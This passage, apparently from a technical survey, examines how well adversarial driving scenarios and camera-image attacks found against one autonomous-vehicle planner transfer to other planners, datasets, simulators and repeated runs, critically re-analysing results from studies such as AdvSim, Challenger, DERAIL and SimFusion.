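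When a rollout takes GPU-hours, a developer should build a surrogate before choosing a search method. The developer should still test the resulting attacks on the real planner, since many of the attacks in the Stuttgart study failed there.

Decision-based search makes sense when the searcher sees only pass or fail, or already has a failure and wants the smallest change that still causes it. It is also useful for checking a gradient-based search that finds nothing, because a tracker or an abrupt choice between plans can keep the gradient from leading to failures, much as defensive distillation does for image classifiers.

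## Whether failure-inducing inputs transfer to other planners

An outsider who searches on a surrogate planner gains nothing unless the failures also happen on the target. Testers care about transfer because a scenario that makes several planners fail suggests a weakness in how people build them, whereas one that makes a single planner fail may reveal a bug or just an accident of timing. Sadeghi and colleagues never ran their two planners in the same scenario, so the perception errors in their study cannot show whether failures transfer.

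### Replaying a scenario or reacting to the planner

Suppose a search has found a path for a nearby car that makes planner A crash. In a replay test, the car follows the same path while planner B drives. In a reactive test, the car adjusts its path in response to how planner B drives.

Replay is the stricter test, and it is sensitive to timing. Suppose the car cuts in 2 metres ahead of planner A after five seconds. If planner B drives at 11 m/s instead of 12, it will be 5 metres further back, and the gap will be 7 metres. Planner B may handle close cut-ins just as badly, but the replay doesn't test it on one. Open-loop tests reduce this problem because every planner starts its plan from the same recorded position.

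A reactive adversary would slow down and cut in 2 metres ahead of planner B as well. Its success would show that the method of attack transfers, but not that the original input does, because the adversary gets new information from the target in every run. If it trains against planner B first, the test is close to a new search. An attacker could react like this while driving the other car, but not after parking a van or leaving a box by the road.

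### How to measure transfer

Raw failure rates can make transfer look much higher than it is. Let *F*(A→B) be the share of scenarios made against planner A in which planner B fails, and *F*(0→B) the share in which B fails before anyone modifies them. The useful quantity is the difference:

$$E(A \to B) = F(A \to B) - F(0 \to B)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Scenarios | Planner A fails | Planner B fails |
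|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5% | 20% |
| Made against A | 60% | 30% |
| Made against B | 10% | 50% |

Planner B fails in 30% of the scenarios made against planner A, half as often as A itself. But B already fails in 20% of the unmodified scenarios, so the modifications add only 10 percentage points. Scenarios made against B add 30 points to its failure rate, so those made against A are about a third as effective on B. Transfer from A to B is a poor guide to transfer from B to A, because scenarios made against B add only 5 points to A's failure rate, compared with 55 for those made against A.

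These rates cover all the scenarios, including those in which the search failed against its own target. An attacker who first checks each scenario on a surrogate needs a conditional rate, the share of scenarios defeating A that also defeat B. In this example it could be from 0 to 50%, depending on how many of the 30% that defeat B are among the 60% that defeat A.

### Transfer between image classifiers

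Images that fool one classifier often fool others, even ones with a different architecture or different training data, which is why surrogate attacks on classifiers work. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning similar weights for the same task. In their linear model, even a slight similarity is enough. If all weights are equally large and a share *q* of them have the same sign in both networks, a change aimed at the first network shifts the second's score by 2*q* − 1 times as much as the first's. In the earlier ImageNet example, the first network's score shifted by 10.5. If 55% of the signs match, the second's still shifts by about 1.05, compared with 0.03 for random signs. Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, because two networks can give different wrong answers.

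### Four lidar-based systems on each other's scenes

In AdvSim (2021), Wang and colleagues ran a separate search against each of their four systems, then replayed the resulting scenes to the other three, again in open loop. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision.

| Scenes made against | Imitation learning | Neural Motion Planner | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
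| Imitation learning | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

On average, a system crashed in 32.8% of the scenes made against it and 18.0% of those made against another system. These rates overstate transfer because systems also crashed in some unmodified scenes. Subtracting the crash rates for unmodified scenes leaves increases of 18.9 percentage points for scenes made against the system itself and 4.1 for those made against another system, about a fifth as much.

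Scenes found by searching against P3 transferred best, raising the collision rate by 6.0 points for the imitation learner, 9.7 for the Neural Motion Planner and 10.1 for PLT. Wang and colleagues link this to P3's robustness, since it had the lowest collision rate in unmodified scenes. A search has to create a harder situation to make a good planner fail, and a harder situation is more likely to make other planners fail too. PLT also uses the same backbone network as P3, which may have helped. The shared backbone cannot be the whole explanation, because scenes found against PLT raised P3's collision rate by only 4.6 points.

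The scenes made against the imitation learner transferred worst. Both PLT and P3 crashed less often in them than in the unmodified scenes. This decrease may be real, because moving the nearest vehicle can remove a danger that was in the recording, but it could also be chance. With 409 scenes, a collision rate of 12% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and several differences in the table are only two or three points.

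Wang and colleagues also measured how far each plan ended from the human driver's position after five seconds. Every system deviated most in the scenes designed to make it fail. For the Neural Motion Planner, the distance was 13.24 metres in those scenes, 9.91 to 10.76 metres in scenes designed for the other systems, and 9.31 metres in the unmodified scenes.

PLT's results suggest that scenes made against one planner can put a vehicle in another planner's way but barely change its plans. In scenes made against P3, PLT's plans ended 5.23 metres from the human position, compared with 5.10 metres in unmodified scenes, yet its collision rate nearly doubled. An average can hide large changes in a few scenes, but the most likely explanation is that PLT mostly planned as it would have anyway, and a vehicle was now in the way. In scenes made against PLT itself, the distance rose to 7.32 metres, because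 the search had also found ways to change PLT's plans.

The collision table doesn't show how often one planner crashed in the scenes where another did. P3 crashed in 32.0% of its own scenes and PLT in 22.2% of the same set, but they may have crashed in different scenes. PLT may have crashed in anywhere from none to 69% of the scenes where P3 crashed.

The table also shows the risk of judging a new planner by an old planner's failures. In scenes from the search aimed at P3, PLT had a lower collision rate than P3 (22.2% compared with 32.0%), but in scenes from the search aimed at PLT, P3 had the lower rate (13.1% compared with 31.6%). A new planner that passes most of the scenarios the old one failed may therefore fail in different scenarios rather than be safer.

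### The same scenes on four camera-based planners

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for difficult scenes without running a planner, so the search cannot favour one planner's weaknesses over another's. It takes a recorded nuScenes scene and picks one background vehicle as the adversary. A diffusion model proposes paths for that vehicle, and a motion model computes how it would actually move. The score rewards coming close to the ego vehicle's recorded path and penalises collisions or leaving the road. The search adds noise to the best candidates and refines them for five rounds. After the last round, a neural renderer turns the scene into video from six cameras.

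Xu and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners on 156 of these scenes. They also rendered the original scenes, to check whether artificial video alone would cause failures. The rates below are the share of plans that collide, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Original video | Original scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
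| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Collision rates were about 7 to 19 times higher than on the re-rendered originals, so the renderer accounts for little of the increase. Since none of the four planners guided the search, this is good evidence that some traffic situations are hard for all of them. The situations were not equally hard for each planner, however, as VAD's collision rate was nearly seven times SparseDrive's.

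Scoring greatly increases the failure rate, even though the score uses no information about the planner. In a smaller test on 20 scenes, UniAD failed in 6.17% of samples with the full method and in 0.13% when Xu and colleagues removed the scoring.

To test transfer more directly, they used each of the four planners in turn as a filter, keeping only the scenes in which it collided at least once and running the other three on those scenes. They report that "a substantial portion" of these scenes also made other planners fail.

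This way of counting makes high rates easy to reach, because each scene contains about 39 samples and a collision in any of them counts as a failure. About 2.4% of SparseDrive's three-second plans collided in the adversarial scenes. If those collisions were spread at random, SparseDrive would fail in 62% of scenes, whichever planner had done the filtering. The same calculation gives about 14% for the re-rendered originals. Both figures should be lower in practice, because samples are only half a second apart and real collisions will cluster in fewer scenes. Even so, a pairwise rate would show that one planner's failures help to predict another's only if it were higher than the target's failure rate over all the adversarial scenes. The description of the test includes no such comparison.

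Planners that learn from the same recordings may pick up the same false expectations, and so share failures, whatever their architecture. In one scene, a car overtakes on the right, but UniAD predicts that the car will turn right and does not yield. Xu and colleagues suspect that this prediction comes from the training data, in which cars in the right lane usually do turn right.

### Adversaries that adapt to a new planner

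*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is designed to transfer an adversary from one planner to another with little retraining. A diffusion model trained on nuScenes jointly generates plausible movements for all the background vehicles, which replan during the run. A smaller reward model estimates which movements will lead to a collision with the ego vehicle, and its gradient steers the diffusion model towards them. Only the reward model needs adjusting for a new target planner, and the collision rate rose for every new target within 90 warm-up steps.

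The AdvDiffuser paper compared its method with its own versions of AdvSim and STRIVE, which search before the run, and with Adv-RL, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning that, like AdvDiffuser, reacts during the run. The source and target planners were a rule-based planner and two learned traffic models, SimNet and TrafficSim. The table gives the collision rate of the rule-based planner, which was 8.45% on replayed recordings.

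| Method | Made against the rule-based planner | Made against SimNet | Made against TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% |

Even against its own target, AdvDiffuser raised the collision rate only 2.6 points above the rate on replayed recordings, so it had little effect to lose when the source changed, though Xie and colleagues stress that it lost none. AdvSim kept about three quarters of its 10-point effect and still caused the most collisions. The sample is also small. Most of the printed rates are exact multiples of 1/426, which suggests 426 test scenarios. If so, AdvDiffuser caused 47 collisions, compared with 36 in the replayed recordings, and its improvement with TrafficSim as the source is two collisions. STRIVE may also have been at a disadvantage,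 because Xie and colleagues limited it to 20 rounds of optimisation. It had a much larger effect on a rule-based planner in Rempe and colleagues' own test.

AdvSim transferred much better here than among the four lidar-based systems, possibly because these planners receive the true positions of other vehicles. Scenes made against a lidar-based system can exploit its detection errors, which another system may not share. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their planners and scenes, and the newer one uses its own version of the method.

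Attacks transferred least well to the rule-based planner, which collided in 9.6% to 16.2% of scenarios made against learned planners. The learned planners collided in 15.5% to 33.3% of scenarios made against other planners. Xie and colleagues think this is because the rule-based planner has little in common with the learned ones. However, they do not give the learned planners' collision rates on replayed recordings. If a learned planner already collides in 15% of those, a rate of 17% under attack would mean the attack had little effect.

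There is some evidence that attacks transfer better when the adversary resembles the target planner. AdvDiffuser did best against a planner built from an unguided version of its own diffusion model, whichever source planner was used. An adversary can obstruct the target more easily when it can predict the target's next move.

### Changing the camera image

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used a method called DERAIL to attack four planners through the front camera image. Each planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths and follows the highest-scoring one. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, and three versions of a planner called GTRS have between 4,096 and 16,384. The attack uses the target planner's gradients to change pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255. It aims to make the planner choose candidates that rush forward, drift sideways or brake abruptly.

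| Planner | Collision rate, normal images | Encoder attack | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

DERAIL worked on all four planners with the same objective, whose three parts were weighted the same way each time. This shows that the method is general, but it doesn't show that the images transfer, because Bouzidi and colleagues computed new pixel changes for each planner from that planner's gradients. The three versions of GTRS are the only model family among their targets. They describe transfer within a family as only partial and discuss how to make the attacks more transferable. An attacker without the target planner's weights should therefore not expect to reach the collision rates in the last column.

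The encoder attack helps to explain why. It distorts the features that the planner extracts from the image as much as possible, without trying to make the planner choose any particular path. The attack hardly changed DiffusionDrive's collision rate and moved the GTRS rates by −2.2 to +4.7 points. Pixel changes designed for one planner may affect another in a similar way, disturbing its features without pushing it towards a path that leads to a crash.

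Whether an attack appears to transfer also depends on how success is measured. In a test on a single recorded drive, Bouzidi and colleagues placed a patch with a random pattern in the image. Their "attack success rate" for the patch was 100% against GTRS-Aug, but the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. An attack could therefore appear to transfer well by their measure without causing more collisions.

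### Why traffic scenarios may transfer better than pixel changes

Moving a car into the ego vehicle's path changes the real situation, so every planner has to deal with it. A small pixel change leaves the road as it was and causes a crash only through the target planner's particular weights, so a planner with different weights may not react at all. PLT's collisions in P3's scenes fit this explanation, since PLT's plans hardly changed but the other vehicles' movements did.

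The size of the search space also affects transfer. A search over millions of pixel values can find many changes that affect only one network. A vehicle's path has far fewer variables, all constrained by how a car can move, so a search over paths has fewer ways to exploit one planner's peculiarities. A path search can also run without a planner, as Challenger's does.

By the same reasoning, some changes to a vehicle's path should not transfer well. DTP-Attack moves a car by less than a metre to change one predictor's forecast, without putting the car in the ego vehicle's way. Like a pixel attack, and unlike a cut-in that leaves two metres of space, it depends on how a particular network responds to a small change in its input.

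The evidence that scenarios transfer better than pixel changes is still indirect, because none of these studies tried both on the same planners. DiffusionDrive appears in both Challenger and DERAIL, but with different scenes and different measures of failure. A fair comparison would search for both scenarios and pixel changes against one planner until each kind defeated it equally often, then replay both sets on a second planner. Even scenarios often transfer weakly, as the AdvSim results show. The benefit of training on attacks also depends partly on which planner the attacks targeted, since DiffusionDrive gained much more in the Stuttgart study from attacks on itself than from attacks on SparseDrive.

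### Unavoidable collisions transfer perfectly

If a car swerves into the ego vehicle from one metre away, every planner will crash. A search that produces many such scenarios will appear to transfer very well while revealing nothing about any planner. Suppose a share *u* of the failures found against planner A are unavoidable, and planner B fails in a share *t* of the avoidable ones. The measured transfer rate is

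$$R = u + (1 - u)\,t$$

With *u* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.1, *R* is 37%, although only one avoidable failure in ten transfers. About 20% of KING's scenarios and 13% of STRIVE's collisions with the rule-based planner had no known safe solution. If searches like these kept such cases, their transfer rates would be at least 20% and 13% even if no avoidable failure transferred. Subtracting the failure rate on unmodified scenarios does not correct for this, because the search created the unavoidable collisions.

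Testers have to check that each scenario has a safe solution. AdvSim and Challenger both require the human driver's recorded path to stay free of collisions after the other vehicle has moved, so scenes with no safe solution cannot explain the transfer in either study.

AdvDiffuser has no comparable check. Its reward model rewards hitting the ego vehicle and penalizes background vehicles only for hitting each other or leaving the road. An adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle can follow and ram it, which would work about equally well on any planner. AdvDiffuser's steady collision rate across sources could therefore reflect either good transfer or unavoidable collisions, and the published rates do not separate the two.

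However, a free path in the recording is only a weak guarantee that the planner could have avoided the danger. The human driver may have changed lanes early for an unrelated reason and avoided the danger before it appeared. A planner that stayed in its lane would have needed hindsight to choose the same path. The Stuttgart study's check was stricter because its escape paths included a one-second reaction delay.

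Another planner can also show that a failure was avoidable. Wang and colleagues retrained PLT on scenes made against it, then tested it on scenes made against P3. Its collision rate on the P3 scenes fell from 22.2% to 15.1%, so at least three in ten of the original collisions were avoidable. After P3 was retrained on scenes made against it, its collision rate also fell, from 14.0% to 11.6% on scenes made against the Neural Motion Planner and from 13.1% to 10.8% on scenes made against PLT. This check can't use the planner whose transfer rate is being measured, because keeping only the scenarios in which that planner does not fail would make the rate zero.

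Some avoidable scenarios give the planner so little time to react that nearly every planner will fail. At 12 m/s, a car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 25 metres ahead, the planner has about 1.2 seconds to start braking. If it appears at 15 metres, the planner has about 0.3 seconds. Both collisions are avoidable, but two planners that fail in the second case may have nothing in common except a slow reaction. Reporting transfer separately for different amounts of available reaction time would show how much of the transfer comes from scenarios that leave little time to react.

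## Whether failures carry over to other scenarios and simulators

A tester can also keep the planner and change the road, the traffic or the simulator. Whether a failure carries over then depends on what she reuses. She can reuse the exact input, such as a list of detections to delete at particular time steps, or just a pattern, such as a late cut-in, with new distances and timings for each scenario. She can also reuse a learned adversary, a network that takes the current traffic as input and outputs a nearby car's next movement, so it produces new inputs wherever it runs.

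### An exact input and the weakness behind it

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on a van at 4 m/s. The van disappears from the object list at 4.0 seconds, when the gap is 10 metres, and reappears at 6.4 seconds. Even if the ego vehicle does not speed up, only 0.4 metres remain. The ego vehicle needs 1.3 metres to match the van's speed when braking at 6 m/s², so it hits the van.

In another scenario, the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away at 4.0 seconds. The same deletion leaves a gap of about 20 metres, and the planner brakes normally. In a third scenario, the third entry on the object list is a parked car instead of the van, and deleting it has no effect. Sadeghi and colleagues found that small random changes removed most of their failures even within the original scenario, so an exact copy of a failing input is unlikely to cause a failure in a different scenario.

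The crash happens because the planner treats a vehicle that vanishes from the list as gone from the road. This weakness could cause a crash in any scenario with a vehicle ahead. To test for it in another scenario, the tester would start the deletion when the gap reaches a chosen distance, instead of at a chosen time, and would probably have to search again for how long the deletion must last. In the second scenario, for example, the planner may have slowed down by the time the gap shrinks to 10 metres, in which case a crash would need a longer deletion.

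Some evidence suggests that the same weaknesses recur across scenarios. The 520 Apollo failures in the SafePlanner study had only 15 causes, and retraining on the crashes KING found also helped at intersections not used in the search.

### A learned adversary on new planners and roads

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary called CARS on nuScenes and then applied it, without retraining, to other planners and datasets. At each step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by their motion relative to the ego vehicle. The highest scorer becomes the adversary, and another vehicle replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row. A diffusion model then generates the adversary's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. This model was tuned with reinforcement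 learning to make the adversary approach and hit the ego vehicle.

To judge who was responsible for a collision, Xiao and colleagues replay it with a reference driver in place of the planner. Their main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. "Fuzzy" means that it grades danger from 0 to 1 and brakes accordingly, instead of switching between safe and unsafe. The model waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 6 m/s². At 12 m/s, it needs about 24 metres to stop. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute it to the planner:

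$$\text{attribution rate} = \frac{\text{collisions that the reference driver avoids}}{\text{all collisions}}$$

This is the share of collisions that are attributable, not a collision rate. Nine attributable collisions out of ten give 90%, whether the ten came from 20 runs or 2,000. The table gives the rates under FSM. All totals except the first are calculated from the published rates and the numbers of attributable collisions.

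| Planner or dataset | Attribution rate | Attributable collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, planner used in training | 88.7% | 362 | 408 |
| nuScenes, simpler diffusion planner | 87.8% | 158 | about 180 |
| nuScenes, CTG planner | 86.0% | 271 | about 315 |
| AD4CHE, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 359 | about 470 |
| RounD, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 533 | about 927 |

The attribution rate hardly changed with the two replacement planners, but the adversary may not have been equally effective against them. If all three planners drove the same number of runs, the simpler diffusion planner had fewer than half as many collisions as the original. All three planners are diffusion models, so the test provides no evidence about rule-following planners.

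A plausible explanation for the drop on RounD is that FSM can only brake along the path the planner took, and braking resolves fewer conflicts when cars meet at an angle on a roundabout. A driver who could steer might have avoided some collisions that FSM could not. The choice of reference also matters on nuScenes, where a Japanese model of a careful driver gives 79.7% and a set of formal safety distances gives 97.1%.

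Xiao and colleagues describe their 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of collisions that were avoidable, because steering could only raise it. But their formula for the replay subtracts FSM's braking from the speed the planner drove. If the planner was already braking at 4 m/s² and FSM adds 6, the reference car slows at 10 m/s², far beyond FSM's limit. Some collisions may therefore count as avoidable only because the replay adds FSM's braking to the planner's.

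The same check gave STRIVE an attribution rate of only 7.3%, although Rempe and colleagues found that 87% of its collisions with a rule-based planner were avoidable. The two results come from different planners, implementations and definitions of "avoidable", so neither number is a fixed property of the method. The high rate for CARS may result more from how its adversary moves than from direct optimisation for responsibility. Its published training reward includes a bonus for collisions but no term for attribution.

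### Replaying failures in a second simulator

Simulators differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce sensors and physics. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in a simple simulator and in CARLA, and FrenetiX, a motion planner, in CommonRoad and BeamNG. The simple simulator gives Autoware Mini the true positions of obstacles and uses a bicycle model for the car's motion, while CARLA adds lidar perception and more detailed physics.

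The pass/fail result was the same in both simulators for 78.5% of scenarios with Autoware Mini and 62.3% with FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios led to a failure in both simulators.

The share of low-fidelity failures that recurred in high fidelity is harder to establish, because the paper is inconsistent. A footnote gives 6.5% for Autoware Mini and 9.3% for FrenetiX, but its other rates imply overall agreement of 62% and 78%, so the two systems are apparently swapped. The footnote's rates also imply that most disagreements were failures only in low fidelity, whereas according to the main text most were failures only in high fidelity. The table corrects the labels and shows both possibilities.

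| System | Recurred, according to the footnote | Recurred, if the main text has the direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | 9.3% | 25.4% |
| FrenetiX | 6.5% | 11.3% |

Either way, at least three quarters of the failures found in the cheap simulator disappeared in the detailed one.

The overall agreement was also close to what chance would produce. Given how often each simulator reported a failure, unrelated verdicts would have agreed about 77% of the time for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX. The actual agreement was about the same for Autoware Mini and slightly lower for FrenetiX. Some scenarios came from searches, which may have favored cases where the simulators differ, so the result may not hold for ordinary traffic.

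Searching only in the low-fidelity simulator worked badly. In the cut-in scenario, six such searches of about 600 tests each found no failures that also occurred in CARLA, while searches run entirely in CARLA found 129 failures on average in about 320 tests. The low-fidelity simulator also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in low fidelity, 20% failed in high fidelity in a pedestrian-crossing scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX.

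Their own method trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the lower-fidelity one only when the classifier predicts agreement. This found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as high-fidelity search alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. Choosing between the simulators at random achieved most of this gain, although they credit the classifier. The classifier improved on random choice by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, this implies that random choice found about 180 failures per search, compared with 102 for high-fidelity search alone and 212 with the classifier.

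A second simulator can also serve as a filter. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in two simulators, on the grounds that these results are less likely to be artifacts of one simulator. But the filter may remove real failures that only the more detailed simulator can reproduce.

Whether failures carry over to a real car has to be tested separately. Both driving systems in the SimFusion study run on research vehicles, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich, but Sorokin and colleagues confirmed failures only in simulation. Their percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many would recur on a test track. The cardboard attack of Lou and colleagues worked on a real vehicle, but not at a higher speed, so even a failure on a real vehicle may depend on a narrow range of conditions.

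### The same scenario run again

Some of the differences in results between simulators may have nothing to do with fidelity, because a single simulator can give different results when the same scenario is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions, and *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reported that many Apollo failures were not completely reproducible.

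In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each scenario ten times to measure how often the outcome changed. In CARLA, with an end-to-end planner, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) gave more than one outcome. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 did, though the planner and scenarios were also different. Two runs count as different if they break any rule a different number of times, so a car that hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second counts as inconsistent even though it fails both times. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail may therefore be lower.

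One of the least consistent scenarios, a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, produced six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the drive. In another, the other car moved over while still behind the ego vehicle, which recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs diverged slightly within the first few simulation steps, mostly because the simulator did not set up the scene in exactly the same way. Osikowicz and colleagues report that the similarity between runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Their measure is the product of the similarities of all the sensor readings and driving commands up to that point, about 480 numbers, so an average similarity of 99.5% brings it below 10%. The runs were therefore much more alike than "10%" suggests,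 but the small differences were still enough to change the result.

A scenario can end differently from run to run even when the planner is deterministic. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Apollo's planner always produces the same plan from the same input. But Apollo's modules run at the same time and exchange messages, so small timing differences change which messages the planner has received when it starts to compute. In 16 of 20 runs of one scenario, Apollo stopped safely behind a car waiting at a light, but in others it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit that car.

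Huai and colleagues then took 658 Apollo collisions found by eight search tools and reran each scenario nine times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 85.7% and 90.9% of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred every time. If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about 32% would have recurred in all nine reruns. Most of the collisions therefore seem to be stable, while a minority recur only some of the time. The 187 that did not recur every time recurred in about 59% of reruns on average.

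To reproduce the unstable failures, Huai and colleagues record the messages between Apollo's modules, reconstruct the planner's input at the moment of the bad decision, and run the planner alone on that input. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. An engineer can use such a test to check a repair, because it fails every time even if the fault appears only once in 100 drives, but it does not show how often the dangerous input arises.

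### What one query misses

If a search runs each input only once, its results don't distinguish failures that always happen from those that happen sometimes. Suppose a search tries 100 inputs. Ten of them each cause a crash in 60% of runs, and the other 90 each do so in 5%. The table shows how many inputs of each kind the search would keep, on average, under three rules.

| Rule for keeping an input | Rollouts | Kept from the 10 that fail often | Kept from the 90 that fail rarely |
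|---|---|---|---|
| A crash in one run | 100 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| At least two crashes in three runs | 300 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| At least two crashes in five runs | 500 | 9.1 | 2.0 |

If the search runs each input only once, it misses four of the ten inputs that matter, and over 40% of the inputs it keeps are nearly harmless. Rerunning only the inputs that crashed would remove most of the nearly harmless ones with few extra runs, but it would not recover the four that passed by luck.

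Boundary searches have a further problem because each step depends on earlier results. In a bisection over how long to hide a vehicle, an interval that causes a crash in 60% of runs will pass in the other 40%, and the search will then rule it out as too short and never try it again. If the search tests three such intervals in a row, it has only a 22% chance of classifying all three correctly.

The random phase errs in the other direction. It keeps a smaller perception error as soon as one run with that error crashes. If ten proposals each have a 10% chance of causing a crash, there is a 65% chance that at least one will crash and become the new starting point. Over many rounds, the search can move towards inputs with tiny errors that rarely cause a crash, then report one that crashed by chance as its best result. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the simulator can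 be made deterministic. Their fixed traffic removes one source of variation, but without repeated runs of the final attacks, it is unclear how well the assumption held.

Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took an average of 13 minutes each in CARLA. At that speed, a search with 51 rollouts takes 11 hours, or 55 hours if each input is run five times. A faster option is to run each input once during the search, repeat an input before using it as a new starting point, and report how often the final input fails over many runs.

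Some researchers discard inconsistent tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its cases. Discarding them makes a dataset cleaner but can remove real faults. A planner that crashes in 60% of runs of a plausible scenario is dangerous, and a failure rate describes it better than a single pass or fail result.

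### Traffic that cannot react

Fixing the paths of other vehicles makes runs easier to repeat, but it removes their drivers' reactions. Suppose the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 12 m/s. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 24 metres, so there is no crash. A car on a fixed path keeps its speed, covers the 30 metres in 2.5 seconds, and hits the ego vehicle if it is still there.

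The planner made a mistake whether the traffic is fixed or reactive, because its move required another driver to brake hard. But the crash with fixed traffic may not happen in a simulator with reactive traffic, and a tester who counts only crashes would then miss the mistake. A rule that limits how hard other drivers must brake would catch it in both simulators. After the one-second reaction, the oncoming driver has 18 metres left and must brake at 4 m/s² or more to stop in time. If the rule allows at most 3 m/s², the planner fails whether or not the cars collide.

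Fixed traffic can also hide crashes. A driver who swerves to avoid the ego vehicle may hit a cyclist, and one who brakes suddenly may be rear-ended. Neither crash can happen if every other vehicle follows its recorded path.

CARS uses both reactive and replayed traffic. During the original run, the adversary adapts to the ego vehicle, but when the reference driver takes over, the adversary repeats its old path. If the reference driver slows down early, the replayed adversary may pass safely in front, whereas one that was still reacting might have slowed down too and caused the collision anyway. The attribution rate, which CARS uses to measure responsibility, therefore shows whether a careful driver could have avoided that particular movement, but not whether one could have avoided an adversary that kept reacting.
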